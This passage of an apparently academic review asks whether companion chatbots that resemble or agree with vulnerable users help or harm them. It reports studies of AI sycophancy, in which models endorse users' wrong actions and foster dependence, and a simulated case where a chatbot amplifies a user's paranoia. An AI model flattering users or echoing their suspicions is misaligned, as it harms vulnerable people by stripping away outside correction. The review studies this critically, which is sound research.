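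Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled six trials and found a similar reduction in suicidal ideation among vulnerable people, of 0.22 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). They found no clear effect on attitudes towards seeking help or intentions to seek it. These trials therefore offer least support for the last step in the proposed protective chain, where Nadia writes to her tutor.

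The trials also do not show that likeness produced the benefit. Martina had been suicidal, like her readers, but she also explained what had helped her, and the control article had neither element. Niederkrotenthaler, Arendt and Till came closer to isolating the effect of likeness in *Predicting intentions to read suicide awareness stories*. They gave some of their 104 students a recovery story told by a student, and others the same story told by someone socially unlike them. Of those who read the student's version, 82 percent wanted to read similar material in future, compared with 50 percent of those who read the other. Readers who were more depressed identified more with the student, which increased their interest.

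In the film experiment, vulnerable viewers were more drawn than other viewers to the character who died, but not to the one who recovered. The student story suggests that they can also be drawn to a character who recovers, if that character's life resembles theirs. But wanting to read more doesn't mean that a reader feels better. A companion app would count the same response as engagement whether the character was protecting or destabilising the user.

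### A chatbot that shares the user's trouble

A chatbot could tell each user a version of Martina's story, with details matched to that user. Few trials, if any, have compared a chatbot that claims to share an at-risk user's difficulty with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The nearest evidence comes from general samples. Zhu and colleagues' participants were more willing to seek support from a chatbot that claimed experiences like theirs, and more anxious participants felt closer to Castiello and colleagues' anxious persona. Neither experiment tested whether the support helped.

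The protective chain may be harder to maintain in a conversation than in an article. Martina has already recovered when the article begins, and every reader sees her call the crisis line. A chatbot, however, adapts to what the user writes. If Nadia writes hopelessly for an hour, Juno may start to sound hopeless too, even if its instructions describe someone who has recovered. A trial would have to check the transcripts for this.

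Readers of Martina's article could also believe that a real person had survived and that they might too, which may be why a story of coping helps. To test whether an invented story works as well, researchers could give all participants the same story and tell half of them that an AI had made it up.

### Agreement without resemblance

The agents discussed so far resembled users without agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the opposite case, AI that agreed with users but did not particularly resemble them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, AI still endorsed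 the person's actions 51 percent of the time.

In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and the rest to one that did not. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

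Another of the experiments, with 804 people, helps to separate the effects of agreement and human-likeness. Participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised their sense of being right by two points. Style had no significant effect on that judgment or on their willingness to make amends. In a third experiment, participants trusted the same reply more when they believed a person had written it, but it did not influence their judgments more.

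An agent can have a warm style without resembling the user, so these results don't rule out an effect of similarity. Eder and colleagues' debate experiment comes closer to testing for one. In it, shared opinion improved people's ratings but shared personality did not.

"Similarity" is a confusing term here because it also covers shared opinion. An agent can resemble Nadia in temperament or history, or it can share her belief that people were laughing in the seminar. Only the shared belief would keep the agent from correcting her. Someone who has also been afraid of seminars may be well placed to tell her that nobody was laughing.

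Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of the gap came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. This matters for vulnerable users because someone who already thinks badly of herself may take criticism harder than the average participant. The effects held across personality and demographic traits, and the researchers concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible, but they did not recruit people in a crisis.

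They did find that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. So Nadia can start to lose outside correction within a single conversation, before she has withdrawn from anyone.

An experiment would need four versions of Juno to separate the effects of resemblance and agreement. Juno would either share Nadia's difficulty or not, and would either accept Nadia's account of events or question it. Martina's article resembles the version that shares the difficulty and offers another way of seeing it, while Cheng and colleagues' agreeing model resembles the version that agrees without sharing the difficulty. If agreement causes the harm, both agreeing versions should make Nadia surer that the others despise her. If a shared low mood causes it, both versions that share her difficulty should make her feel worse, even the one that questions her. The destabilising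 chain predicts that a fellow sufferer who agrees with everything would be worst, but that is also the version researchers would find hardest to justify giving to somebody at risk.

Researchers could instead study people who already use an agreeable companion. They could randomly give half of them a version that questions them more, then track whether those users talk to more people and how they feel after a month.

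### How two parties can strengthen one belief

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) present the model closest to the destabilising chain. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, and call it bidirectional belief amplification.

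The process starts when a user voices a suspicion. People tend to rate validation highly, so training on their ratings inclines the chatbot to agree. The user becomes more confident, and their messages reflect this. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including those messages, so that reply supports the suspicion more strongly.

An agent that echoes a user's belief persuades her only if she takes its agreement as evidence. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other students despise her (odds of 1 to 4), and assumes that Juno is twice as likely to agree if this is true than if it is false. Each time Juno agrees, the odds double, to 1 to 2, then 1 to 1, then 2 to 1. After three agreements she puts the chance at 67 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the students. If she had realised that Juno would agree either way, she would have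 stayed at 20 percent.

Resemblance could affect this calculation in either direction. Nadia might give Juno's opinion more weight because Juno has been through the same thing, or less because she expects a fellow sufferer to take her side. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, which suggests that a neutral-sounding assistant could be more persuasive. However, they measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because they were already persuaded.

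Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea in 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns, and each one's paranoia increased the other's. This shows how the model tends to respond to paranoid messages, but not how a person would, because the simulated users were also a language model working from written instructions.

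In this model the chatbot doesn't need to resemble the user at first, because it becomes more like them as they talk. Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people have fewer chances to check their beliefs with anyone else. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them, which would reduce those chances further. The first two groups would be at risk with any agreeable chatbot, whether or not it resembled them. For socially anxious people, similarity might add to the attraction.

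Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to a chatbot's influence on their beliefs. They cite one study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor of these shifts.

### Three weeks with a companion

A randomised trial can show whether ordinary use of a companion sets off either chain of effects. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished did their assigned task on more than six days a week.

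The chatbot users and the word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a general measure of social health, or in how much they felt the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot users wanted company and support more than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end of the study. The chats may have made people want company without satisfying that desire, or reminded them how much they enjoyed company. Guingrich and Graziano did not measure self-concept clarity.

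People who wanted more company on the first day later attributed more human qualities to Replika (ρ = 0.40), and those who attributed more human qualities to it reported a greater effect on their social lives (ρ = 0.52). In a mediation analysis, the indirect effect of wanting company on reported social impact through anthropomorphism was 0.16 (0.54 × 0.30), out of a total effect of 0.29. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism.

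The trial randomly assigned participants to use Replika, but it did not randomly assign how much they anthropomorphised it, so the link between anthropomorphism and reported impact is still a correlation. Some participants may also tend to give high ratings whatever the question. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported more impact from them (ρ = 0.33). This link was weaker than with Replika, but a relationship with the games is unlikely to explain it.

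People who saw Replika as more human mostly described its impact as positive, but their scores on the separate social health scale were no different. Either the scale missed a real benefit or they credited Replika with one that wasn't there. For the protective chain to hold, somebody else would need to see the improvement, such as a friend who hears from Nadia more often.

The mental health app Betwixt shows the same gap between liking an agent and being better off. Users move through a dreamlike story as its protagonist, guided by a scripted mentor called the Voice. Tschopp and Klein (2026), in *Immerse & befriend*, surveyed 348 users. Those who saw the Voice as a friend or felt absorbed in the story enjoyed the app more and were more inclined to continue, but neither response was associated with lower stress.

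People who were more stressed had slightly stronger intentions to keep using the app (r = 0.17). They may have felt they needed it, while those it had helped may have stopped using it before the survey. A single survey can't distinguish an app that does nothing for stress from one that helps somewhat and attracts stressed people. But it does show that people's warm feelings about an agent and plans to return to it are poor indicators of how they are coping.

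### Self-concept clarity and problem gaming

Researchers have studied the last step of the destabilising chain for longer in games. Problem gaming is gaming that a person struggles to control and that damages the rest of their life. Surveys of gamers have linked it to both strong identification with an avatar and low self-concept clarity. A common explanation is that someone who is unsure who she is can adopt a character's more definite identity, and then finds it hard to stop playing because she would lose that identity.

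If so, the avatar's likeness to the player isn't what causes trouble, which fits the finding that *World of Warcraft* players with lower well-being had characters less like themselves. The equivalent risk for Nadia would be a Juno with the confidence she lacks, since a Juno who shared her shyness would have less confidence for her to borrow.

Low self-concept clarity could also come before heavy gaming rather than result from it. In Liu, Lo and colleagues' flawed survey of companion-app users, more attached users had a clearer sense of themselves, the opposite of what the chain predicts. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to measure clarity before people install the app.

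Heavy use of companion chatbots doesn't lead to the same result for everyone. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users and sorted them statistically into seven types. Two types had similarly high scores for problematic use, which includes losing control over it. One, 18 percent of the sample, was less lonely than average and had adequate social connections, while the other, 14 percent, was lonely and preferred chatbots to people. Session length did not predict loneliness once the researchers accounted for personality and social networks.

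The seven types overlap a great deal and are better understood as regions of a continuous range than as separate kinds of people. The contrast still suggests that other people in a user's life account for much of the difference in outcomes. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes cite research in which social support accounted for a significant part of the link between psychological problems and problematic gaming. Nadia's sister might therefore matter more to how the winter turns out than anything in Juno's profile.

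### What differs for adolescents

Nearly all the participants in these chatbot studies were adults. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 38 on average, and Guingrich and Graziano's were 34. But *The Re-Enchanting Machine* (2026), a theoretical paper on how children and adolescents attribute minds to AI, cites surveys in which about two-thirds of American teenagers had used chatbots and more than a quarter used them daily.

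The paper gives several reasons why adolescents might respond differently. They are still working out who they are, partly by trying out ways of presenting themselves, and they are turning from family to peers for support and approval. They can already imagine another mind in detail, but the abilities that would help them keep some distance from an AI are still developing. The paper calls this kind of mismatch a "developmental attribution gap". It presents these ideas as hypotheses and says that long-term evidence is lacking.

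Each of them could strengthen either chain. A companion that seems to be the user's own age might influence a 15-year-old more than it would influence Nadia, because peer approval matters more at that age. That would make a good example more useful and bad advice more dangerous. A teenager could use the companion to rehearse a difficult conversation or to avoid having it. The small shift in self-description that Li and colleagues measured in adults might also matter more in someone whose self-concept is less settled, though nobody has shown that it does.

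Some evidence suggests that adolescents can benefit from hearing from a peer who has recovered. In Vienna, 14- to 19-year-olds who watched a 17-year-old describe how he got help during a suicidal crisis reported slightly less suicidal thinking than those who watched him talk about healthy living. Identification with him accounted for part of the difference. Four weeks later the difference was no longer reliable, but the first group was still more willing to seek professional help.

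The boy in the video told every viewer the same story, which led to a teacher, friends and professional help. Teenagers made the video under a researcher's supervision, and a panel of experts chose it. A companion app offers a teenager thousands of characters that haven't had that scrutiny, and she can keep editing the one she picks until it agrees with her.
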